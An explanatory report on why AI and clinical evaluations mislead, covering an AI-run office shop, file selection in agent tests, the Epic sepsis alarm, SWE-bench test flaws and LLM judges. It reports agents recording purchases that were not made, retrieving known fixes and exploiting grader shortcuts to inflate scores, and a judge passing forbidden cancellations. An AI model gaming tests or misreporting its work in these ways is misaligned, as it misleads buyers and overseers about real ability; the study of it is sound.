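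Anthropic, which makes Claude, worked with Andon Labs to have Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and reported the results in June 2025. The model, named Claudius, managed a small fridge and some baskets of goods, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. Claudius turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also bought tungsten cubes, which staff had requested partly as a joke, and sold them at a loss.

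Much of the damage came from conversations in which employees talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free goods. It also offered a 25% staff discount, even though almost all its customers were staff. It agreed to end the discounts after someone pointed this out, then brought them back within days. The customers in Vending-Bench could only buy or not buy, so the simulation could not measure whether an agent could withstand haggling. But Anthropic's employees were unusually determined to make the agent misbehave, so the office was a harsher test than most shops would be.

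Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop was doing much better by December 2025. Weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, and the business had expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and had given Claudius a customer database, a proper web browser and a stock list showing what each item had cost. One of the most useful changes was a rule that Claudius must check prices and delivery times before answering a request. A second agent, which acted as chief executive, was less helpful. Discounts fell by about 80% after Anthropic added it, but refunds tripled, and it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused.

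It is hard to tell how much of the recovery came from the better model, because the tools and instructions changed too. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so some of the improvement may have come from easier conditions. When people did push, they still found weaknesses. Claudius was ready to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which US law has banned since 1958, and it offered someone a security job below the minimum wage.

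By June 2026, Andon Labs had moved on to AI-run shops and cafés. Petersson said the vending business had become so good that he did not think humans could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). An agent at a San Francisco shop had hired two full-time workers, and a café in Sweden had passed a labour inspection. This is real progress, since the software had been giving away tungsten cubes a year earlier. But Petersson was describing his own company's work and gave no profit figures, so his account does not show that the shops would survive as businesses.

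In one trial, about 25 Fortune journalists asked an agent called Vendo to obtain supplies for a conference. They also tried to trick it, in one case with a forged letter from the hotel, which it rejected. But when it had dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything in a rush the night before. The supplies arrived just in time. Petersson acknowledged that the agent was very good with a single task but became overwhelmed by many in parallel. A benchmark that sets one task at a time would not reveal that problem.

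### The same tasks with more files

Project Vend changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of tidy conditions, whereas Hua and Lian (2026) changed only one in *WorkWorlds*. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from records donated by a real one, including its staff roles, files and access permissions. Two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, wrote eight tasks based on real events, such as assessing a product's shelf life or auditing a change of supplier.

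Each of the eight tasks came in two versions. In one, the agent could see everything the employee with that job could have seen on that date, which for some jobs was 775 files. In the other, it received only the files an expert had selected for the task, typically about nine. Both versions had the same instructions, scoring rules and computing budget. Hua and Lian ran three agents 192 times in total and scored each run against a list of criteria for its task. There were 72 criteria across the eight tasks.

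| Agent | Criteria passed with selected files | Criteria passed with all visible files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 79.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.7% | 59.7% |

The agents passed 76.7% of criteria with the selected files and 68.0% with all of them, mostly because they missed more of the evidence when they had to search for it. They opened the evidence they needed for 90.4% of criteria with the selected files and 72.8% with all of them. Once they had opened it, the extra files made little difference to their pass rates, which were 82.7% and 84.2% respectively. A benchmark that supplies only the right nine documents therefore leaves out part of the employee's job, which is finding them.

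Selecting the files also affected comparisons between agents. Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points with all the files but by only 7.7 with the selected ones, apparently because much of its advantage lay in finding things. The overall ranking stayed the same, although the best agent changed in three of the eight tasks. A buyer who relied on the tidier test would have picked the best agent overall but underestimated its lead.

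Tidy tests do not always raise agents' scores. In a task about defending a validation study, agents scored 13 points lower with the files the experts had selected, possibly because the experts had left out records that explained the others. Swapping one expert's selection for the other's also changed the score on the same task by 6.6 points on average, a third of the gap between the best and worst agents.

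The experiment used eight tasks from one company, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% interval for the overall difference runs from 1.0 to 15.6 points, so the true difference could be trivial or nearly twice the estimate. Nobody edited a file, sent a message or changed the request while an agent was working, so even the fuller version had fewer disruptions than office work. The experiment cost about $18,000, including roughly $13,000 for the experts, which helps explain why benchmark builders usually settle for a folder of selected files.

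## A hospital sepsis alarm whose accuracy depended on how it was counted

Even a test on real patients in a working hospital can mislead, because the result depends on what counts as a correct prediction and how early it must come. The Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm used at hundreds of American hospitals, is a well-documented example. Researchers have rated its accuracy as anything from excellent to no better than chance, in two cases using a single set of patients.

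Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. One in three people who die in American hospitals has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. But early signs such as a fever or a fast pulse have many other causes, so doctors often recognise sepsis late.

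### From a score to an alarm

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, built the first version of the model from about 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Its director of nursing told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the model uses 50 variables from the patient's record, including vital signs, laboratory results, other illnesses and medication orders. The software turns these into a score between 0 and 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that sets off an alarm.

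At Saint Louis University Hospital, as Aquino (2019) describes, the threshold was 6 in the emergency department and 8 on the wards. When a patient's score reached the threshold, a pop-up warned the clinician of a risk of sepsis. The clinician could open a set of standard sepsis orders, or record that the symptoms didn't fit, that the patient needed further assessment or that treatment had already begun. Staff responded to roughly 50–60% of alarms within 30 minutes. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that at two hospitals in Houston, the pop-up appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart. A patient could therefore have a high score for some time before anyone knew.

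### Version 1 at Michigan

Researchers usually summarise a model like this with its AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and three patients without it score 7, 3 and 1. There are six ways to pair a patient with sepsis with one without it, and the patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

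Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at their medical centre and found an AUC of 0.63.

With a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the alarm went off in 6,971 stays, or 18%. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays, and the alarm caught 843 of these and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. Its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that were correct, was 12%. Staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alarm.

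Most of the 843 patients didn't need the alarm, because doctors gave them antibiotics in good time anyway. That left 183 whom it might have helped, or one in 38 of all the patients it flagged. Michigan's researchers argued that the model added little, since those 183 were only 7% of all patients with sepsis. Epic defended the model by citing the same 183 as patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

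### Why the two AUCs differed

Singh traced the difference to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes to decide which patients had it, although billing practices vary between hospitals and departments. It also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict which patients doctors would recognise as having sepsis, and when. The two sides disagreed about what the model should predict, but Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis.

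Using medication orders as an input made the problem worse. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order can raise the score, and the model appears to have predicted something the doctor already suspected. The Michigan team tried to avoid this by leaving out alarms that came after a clinician had intervened.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study that measured the effect directly. Jenna Wiens and colleagues analyzed the scores that version 1 had given 77,000 adults during routine care. The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay, but fell to 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 with only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the standard test for infection in the blood. So most of the model's apparent skill came from data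 recorded after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis.

The model's accuracy also depended on the hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. Version 1 did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in people who are already very sick. An AUC depends on the patients without sepsis as much as on those with it. A model can easily rank a septic patient above someone with a sprained ankle, so a hospital that includes every visitor to its emergency department will tend to get a higher AUC.

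### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the Michigan team had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had not tuned the model as a hospital would before using it. Jercich quotes the company in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* as saying a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses.

Raising the alarm threshold could reduce false alarms. Epic's own figures, as Aquino reports them, gave a positive predictive value of 16% at a threshold of 4 and 50% at a threshold of 40. But a higher threshold would have missed more cases than the two-thirds already missed. It also couldn't have improved the AUC, which measures how well the scores rank patients with sepsis above those without it and doesn't depend on a threshold. Version 1 had fixed weights, according to Dutta and colleagues, so a hospital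 could change when the alarm went off but not how the model ranked patients.

EHRIntelligence quotes a later study which found that higher thresholds reduced false alarms but missed too many cases and delayed detection. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* covers research that used a threshold several points above most hospitals'. Epic acknowledged the delay there, saying that a lower threshold would give earlier alarms. Both of Epic's replies are correct, but a hospital can't follow both at once.

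The period over which researchers count a success can matter as much as the threshold. Ostermayer and colleagues examined 145,885 emergency visits in Houston in 2023, with the threshold at 6. Over the whole hospital stay, 31.4% of version 1's alarms were true, but only 7.6% were true if sepsis had to begin within six hours after the alarm. The researchers reported a sensitivity of 14.7% for those six hours, but left out 1,703 patients with sepsis whose alarm came at some other time. Including them lowers the sensitivity to 10%. In half of the patients who had both sepsis and an alarm, the alarm came after the sepsis began.

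### Version 2 and its alarms

Epic began work on a second version in February 2021 and released it in 2022. The new version replaced the single weighted sum with a large collection of decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. It also replaced the billing codes with a clinical definition called Sepsis-3, which requires signs of organ failure and a suspected infection. Researchers usually count an infection as suspected when clinicians order antibiotics and a culture.

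Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems that had each retrained it. They found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's staff had given them a range of 0.83 to 0.86, so Epic's main claim held up. Version 1, running in the background on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and did worse at every site. The new model also depended much less on doctors' suspicions. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, another common check for sepsis.

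The number of alarms remained a problem. Wong and colleagues set each site's threshold so that the alarm would catch 60% of cases. They then counted every score above the threshold as an alarm and calculated how many alarms staff would have to check to find one true case.

| Health system | AUC per encounter | Alarms per true case, next 4 hours | Next 12 hours | Rest of stay | Sepsis cases excluded |
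|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 69 | 35 | 8 | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 60 | 26 | 4 | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 24 | 22 | 7 | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 43 | 21 | 4 | 20.0% |

The four-hour figures are so high partly because a warning that comes ten hours early counts as false. A patient whose score stays above the threshold for five hours also produces 20 alarms in this count, although a hospital would normally hide most of the repeats. Silencing repeats for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alarms, but most of the rest were still false.

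The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases.

The last column shows how many patients the accuracy figures leave out. In a patient's first hour, scores vary a lot until the laboratory returns a complete blood count, a routine test of the cells in the blood. Epic therefore recommends ignoring scores from that hour if there is no count. Patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a count had no usable score, so Wong and colleagues excluded them. If those patients count as missed, the alarm's sensitivity falls from 60% to 42% at Michigan and to 54% at Emory. A prediction might have come too late to help some of them, but the alarm would still catch fewer of a hospital's sepsis cases than the 60% figure suggests.

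The alarm was live during the study, which could have made it look more accurate than it was. An alarm might prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates didn't change after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, by hiding the scores from staff. Across 198,494 encounters, they got an AUC of 0.89 with Sepsis-3, 0.94 with the definition the US government uses to judge hospitals' quality, and 0.85 with the one it uses for public health surveillance. The number of sepsis cases in the same patients ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. The mix of patients had an even larger effect. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency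 visits by people who then went home. Among emergency patients who were admitted to hospital, the AUC with Sepsis-3 was only 0.75.

### One patient, hundreds of predictions

The sepsis model scores a patient almost 700 times in a week-long hospital stay, so researchers have to decide whether to judge it once per patient or once per prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) does both, using 31,951 stays at three Tufts hospitals around Boston. Staff could not see the scores, and the hospitals had not retrained the model.

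Counting per patient, the AUC was 0.86, in line with Epic's claim. At a threshold of 25, the alarm caught 62% of patients with sepsis and correctly stayed silent for 87.6% of the others. That sounds accurate, but only 3.3% of stays involved sepsis. In 1,000 stays:

- 33 patients develop sepsis, and the alarm catches 62% of them, or about 20.
- 967 patients do not, and the alarm goes off for 12.4% of them, or about 120.

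So the alarm flags 140 patients, of whom 20, or one in seven, have sepsis. With the same sensitivity and rate of false alarms, more than one alarm in three would be true if 10% of patients had sepsis, and about one in 20 if 1% did. Sepsis was less than a third as common among MetroHealth's patients as among Oregon Health & Science's, which is why MetroHealth had a lower share of true alarms, counted per patient (20% against 26%), despite its higher AUC.

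Tuttle and colleagues found an AUC of only 0.62 when they counted each prediction separately. About 4% of alarms were true, or about 24 false alarms for every true one.

The per-patient method makes the model look more accurate because, for each patient with sepsis, the researchers used only the highest score from the eight hours before it began. Those hours contain about 32 scores, and the model gets full credit if one of them is high. Suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold on Monday, on Tuesday and again on Wednesday afternoon, and sepsis begins on Wednesday evening. The nurse received three alarms, two of them more than a day too early, but the per-patient count records only one success. The researchers could leave out the early alarms because they knew when the sepsis began, which the nurse could not have known in advance.

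Differences in length of stay add to the effect. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, so they had few chances to set off a false alarm. Stays of several weeks without sepsis can lower the model's measured accuracy, because a single high score counts as a false alarm, but such stays were uncommon.

The 0.62 figure shouldn't be taken as the model's true accuracy either. Dutta and colleagues also counted per prediction and found an AUC of 0.84 for sepsis within the next eight hours, while Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.86 for the next four. Both studies used retrained models, which probably explains part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also averaged separate AUCs for each hour of the stay, a method that may have given the model less credit for the fact that most sepsis begins soon after arrival.

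In the Tufts study, silencing the alarm for eight hours after it went off lowered the AUC to 0.53, barely better than guessing. The researchers suggest that early false alarms were common in patients who later developed sepsis, and that each one silenced alarms that would have come closer to the onset. Hospitals mute repeat alarms so that staff will keep paying attention to them, and Wong and colleagues recommend this, but a hospital that does it should test the model with muting switched on.

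Testers of AI agents face a similar choice when an agent attempts each task several times. An agent that succeeds on 30% of its attempts would solve 83% of tasks at least once in five independent tries. The higher figure is useful if a person or program can reliably pick out the successful attempt. Otherwise, the buyer will get something closer to 30%.

### Whether patients do better

A hospital choosing between the two versions can rely on the AUC per encounter, because Wong and colleagues compared both on the same patients. To plan staffing, it needs to know how many alarms its own threshold produces per shift and what share of them are true. That share is counted per alarm because that is how staff receive them. A doctor assessing a flagged patient needs the positive predictive value for similar patients in the same department. But a model could do well on all these measures and still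 not help patients if doctors ignore its alarms or would have treated the patients just as quickly without them.

The best evidence of a benefit comes from a randomised trial of version 1 at MetroHealth in Cleveland in 2019. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that the final analysis covered 598 emergency patients. Clinicians saw the alarms for 285 of them, while the software recorded but hid the alarms for the other 313. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alarm and 3.0 without it. Over the following four weeks, patients in the alarm group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, against 22.5 for the others.

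So an alarm that ranked patients poorly at Michigan seems to have helped patients in Cleveland. The alarms at MetroHealth also went to pharmacists, who could help get the antibiotics to the patient, and the trial can't separate their effect from the model's. The trial took place in a single emergency department and was stopped early because the results were good, and stopping early for that reason tends to exaggerate a benefit. Case Western Reserve University's headline, *Early warning system for sepsis shown to improve survival rates*, overstates the reported result, because days alive and out of hospital can increase through shorter stays even if no additional patient survives.

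The evidence on deaths is weaker. *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (Cull, Brevetta and Gerac, 2023) compared one hospital before and after it switched on version 1's alarms. Among patients with high scores who had not yet received suitable antibiotics, mortality fell from 24.3% to 15.9%. Other changes at the hospital could have contributed, and Dutta and colleagues point out that greater awareness of sepsis may have led doctors to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate without preventing any deaths. Epic told Siwicki that customers reported a 20.6% reduction in sepsis mortality, but didn't describe how those customers measured it.

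Sepsis alarms in general have a better record. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system. Those studies covered various systems, so the result doesn't show the effect of Epic's model.

Neither Wong's team nor Dutta's measured the effect of version 2 on patients, and both call for research on it. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

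## AI-written code that passes the tests but is not accepted

An AI agent's score, like a sepsis alarm's accuracy, depends on what counts as a success. A computer can grade an agent's code by running it and checking what it does, but many of these checks are faulty, and software maintainers want more from a change than the right output.

### How SWE-bench Verified works

SWE-bench Verified was the standard coding benchmark from its release in August 2024 until early 2026. Its 500 tasks come from open-source projects written in Python. Each task begins with a real issue, such as a bug that a user reported, which the project's programmers have since fixed. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and proposes a change.

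The grader then runs two sets of tests on the changed code. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass afterward, which catches fixes that break something else. The agent doesn't see the tests, and it fails the task if any test fails.

Programmers wrote most of these tests to confirm their own bug fixes, and the benchmark reuses them to judge other solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an early attempt to remove the unfair tests. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500.

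### What the maintainers accepted

Maintainers are the programmers who decide which changes enter a project. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which produces documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's tasks and came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. All but 31 had passed the automatic tests.

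METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a change. It also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection in the study doesn't always mean a change is bad. Some decisions depended on taste, and the maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally use.

METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accepted an agent's changes on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%, because it did half as well as human programmers under the same review. Acceptance rates were on average 34.9 percentage points below test scores before the adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. The two gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on nearly 60% of tasks and that the maintainers accepted their changes on a little over 20%, or about a third after the adjustment.

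METR's margin of error leaves out uncertainty about the 68%, which is based on only 47 changes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. The size of the gap is uncertain, but there is little doubt that it existed.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes had bugs or didn't fix the issue, and some broke other code. Better tests could have caught these faults. Other changes worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and a test of what code does can't measure how hard it will be to maintain. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also complained more often that its fixes didn't work. With Opus 4, many outright failures became changes that fell short only on quality, and Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved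 code quality.

METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work, because each had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise a change after hearing from the maintainers. METR thinks better instructions could probably have prevented many of the complaints about style. However, it made acceptance easier for the agents in one way, by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally require.

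Test scores also rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates (standard error 5.5), but this is weak evidence that the gap was widening. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1), and on scikit-learn alone the gap appeared to narrow.

### Newer models and real projects

METR's *Notes* listed no repeat of the study by mid-November 2026, although much stronger models had come out. The closest thing to a repeat is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 projects helped write 150 tasks and listed what they would require of each solution. A solution scores zero if it misses any requirement the maintainer considered necessary for acceptance.

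Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. This works out to roughly 87% on the easiest 50, so the score depends heavily on the choice of tasks. In one task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. When a warning ran over several lines, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way, but if a programmer later changes the function, only the first line will change.

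FrontierCode can't show whether METR's gap has closed, because it uses different tasks and no maintainer reviews the individual changes. An AI model grades some of the requirements instead.

Acceptance rates in real projects can be much higher than those METR found. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects accepted 73.5% of the AI-written changes it studied, all of which reorganised existing code. People may have filtered those changes before submitting them or revised them afterwards, which METR's agents couldn't do.

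Real maintainers also judge code imperfectly. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) retested 30 AI-written changes that projects had accepted as speed improvements, and nine gave no significant speedup or made the software slower. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that most rejections came without comment, and that some maintainers rejected changes simply because they looked AI-generated. METR's blind review at least removed that prejudice.

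### Tests that are too strict or too thin

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. One set of tests called a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue didn't mention, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests covered work that the issue didn't describe. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

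Overly strict tests understate an agent's ability. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that solved everything else would score only about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. METR had found a much smaller problem. Its maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests and found a valid one for only one of 27 issues. But OpenAI had picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely.

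Thin tests let incorrect code pass. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes strengthening them by adding tests for parts of the code that the original ones skip, then generating plausible but wrong fixes and adding tests that catch those too. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that of 11,041 changes that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (20%) failed the stronger ones. Some of the 2,184 may still be correct, because it is hard to make a thin test thorough without also making it too strict. The researchers had already revised or removed new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on details of the original programmer's fix.

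The two errors can partly cancel out. Suppose an agent correctly solves 60 of 100 tasks. If strict tests fail ten of its correct changes and thin tests pass eight of its wrong ones, it scores 58%, close to the true 60%, even though 18 of the 100 results are wrong. The score of an agent that writes code in a different style could be off by much more.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

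Here too, many tests were too strict or enforced requirements missing from the task description, while the engineers judged that the tests checked too little on 9.4% of tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken and the best model passes 80%, at least ten percentage points of its score come from broken tasks. Tests that checked too little could account for most of those points, and some agents may also have had the answers.

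### Remembering the answer or looking it up

OpenAI tested for contamination, which is when benchmark tasks or answers appear in a model's training text, by having one model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about SWE-bench Verified. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions in detail, and Gemini could do so when given only a task's ID.

Contamination matters most where the tests are unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the issue didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it had learned of the setting from a later release of the software. An equally able model without that information would probably have failed.

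Agents can also find the answer while they work. Cursor, a company that sells a code editor and its own coding model, had an AI agent read the logs of 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Opus had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful attempts, usually from the public web and sometimes from the project history that came with the task. When Cursor blocked both sources, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while that of the older Claude Opus 4.6 fell by less than a point.

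Opus 4.8's score fell much less than the 63% might suggest. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of its original score, but it lost only 14, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks unaided. A sensible programmer would also look for a published fix. But the higher score misleads buyers, because bugs in a company's private code have no published fix.

### Shortcuts in other benchmarks

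In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 2,385 logs from 15 benchmarks for scores that agents had earned in unintended ways. They counted an available shortcut only if the logs showed that it had affected the result and that the grader had given credit for it.

The share of successful attempts that involved a shortcut ranged from zero to 67% across the benchmarks. It was highest for Frontier Science, a set of research problems, at 331 of 494. Usually the agent had found the paper behind the problem and copied its solution. AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks, came next with 24 of 36, and no other benchmark exceeded 22%. For five of the benchmarks, the researchers had selected logs that already looked suspicious, so those rates don't apply to the benchmarks as a whole. In a hand-checked sample from Frontier Science, the method caught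 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged two of 12 legitimate ones.

Some shortcuts look like good programming. One benchmark timed a program on the same inputs it had used for a warm-up run, so an agent's program stored the answers during the warm-up and looked them up during the timed run. In another case, the grader gave full marks to an empty submission. The researchers could compare scores with and without the shortcut in five cases, and it added between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those cases show how bad the problem can get, but they are too few and too unusual to give a reliable average.

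Four of the five benchmarks with no shortcuts were internal test suites at Tencent, where three of the five researchers work. Private tasks should be harder to look up, so the result is believable, but outsiders can't check it.

### When one AI grades another

Customer service has no equivalent of a software test, so companies often ask a language model to read the conversation and judge whether the agent did well. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares such a judge with the scoring built into tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and can change their records. The scoring checks whether the records end up as they should.

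Across 2,160 conversations, the judge gave the same verdict twice 98.2% of the time but agreed with the built-in scoring only 56.2% of the time. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the built-in scoring failed. Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations. The built-in scoring matched their labels on whether the agent had handled the task correctly 82% of the time, and the judge matched them 58% of the time. Nearly all of the judge's errors favoured the agent. For example, the judge passed a conversation that was polite and ended smoothly, although the agent had cancelled a booking against the airline's policy.

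The labelled sample contained 11 forbidden changes of this kind, and the judge passed all of them. A stronger model passed six. When Im also gave that model the policy document, it caught all 11 but failed most of the conversations in which the agent had been right. A simple rule did better. It flagged any change to the records in a task that called for none and caught all 11, but this was guaranteed because Im's definition of a forbidden change already required an unexpected change to the records. To use the rule, a company would also have to specify which requests should lead to a change.

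The main judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so the 56% probably understates what current judges can do. The human labels were also an imperfect standard. The two labellers, Im and a colleague, at first agreed only 65% of the time on whether the agent had followed the policy, and 74% of the time after they discussed the criteria.

### What a pass rate is still good for

A pass rate is most useful for comparing agents that had the same tasks, tools and web access. Tools alone can make a large difference. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 nano scored 37.4% with one set of tools and 52.1% with another. Web access can reverse a close ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Jain found that Composer 2.5 led Claude Opus 4.6 by about three points with web access and trailed it by more than four without it. A 30-point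 lead under equal conditions is much more likely to reflect ability.

Buyers can also use a pass rate to rule agents out. If the tests are sound, an agent that fails most of them is unlikely to write acceptable code, so the buyer can drop it before paying experienced programmers to review the work of the others. After the purchase, a team can rerun the same tests whenever it changes the model or the instructions. It will then notice a sharp drop in the score, even if the score was never a good predictor of how many of the agent's code changes its own programmers would accept.

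## How small failure rates add up along a line of steps

An accurate pass rate for single tasks can still give a poor idea of a whole job, because most jobs need many steps to go right in a row. Factory engineers have a rule for this. If a line runs only when every station runs, and the stations break down independently, the line's availability (the share of scheduled time in which it can work) is the product of the stations' availabilities:

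line availability = A₁ × A₂ × ... × Aₙ

Two stations at 99% give 98.01%, and every further station removes another 1% of what remains.

| Stations | Line availability with stations at 99% | Line availability with stations at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |

If each of a hundred stations delivers the 99% uptime its supplier promised, the line will still stand idle for 63% of its scheduled time. To run 95% of the time, the line would need stations that average 99.95% uptime, which allows each about 45 seconds of downtime a day.

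The rule somewhat underestimates how much of the time real lines run, because it assumes that stations can break down while the line is stopped. If stations fail only while they are working, a hundred-station line has about 100 one-minute stops for every 99 minutes of running, so it runs about 50% of the time instead of 37%. With 20 stations the difference is small (83% instead of 82%). Failures with a shared cause also reduce running time less than the rule predicts, since a power cut that stops 20 stations at once stops the line only once.

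### Quick repair, spare machines and buffers

A station that stops for one minute after every 99 minutes of work has the same availability as one that stops for an hour after every 99 hours. The owner can raise availability by making breakdowns rarer or by repairing them faster. Halving every repair time on the 20-station line raises its availability from 82% to 90%, even though the machines break down as often as before. To repair machines that quickly, the owner needs a stock of spare parts and technicians who spend much of their shift waiting.

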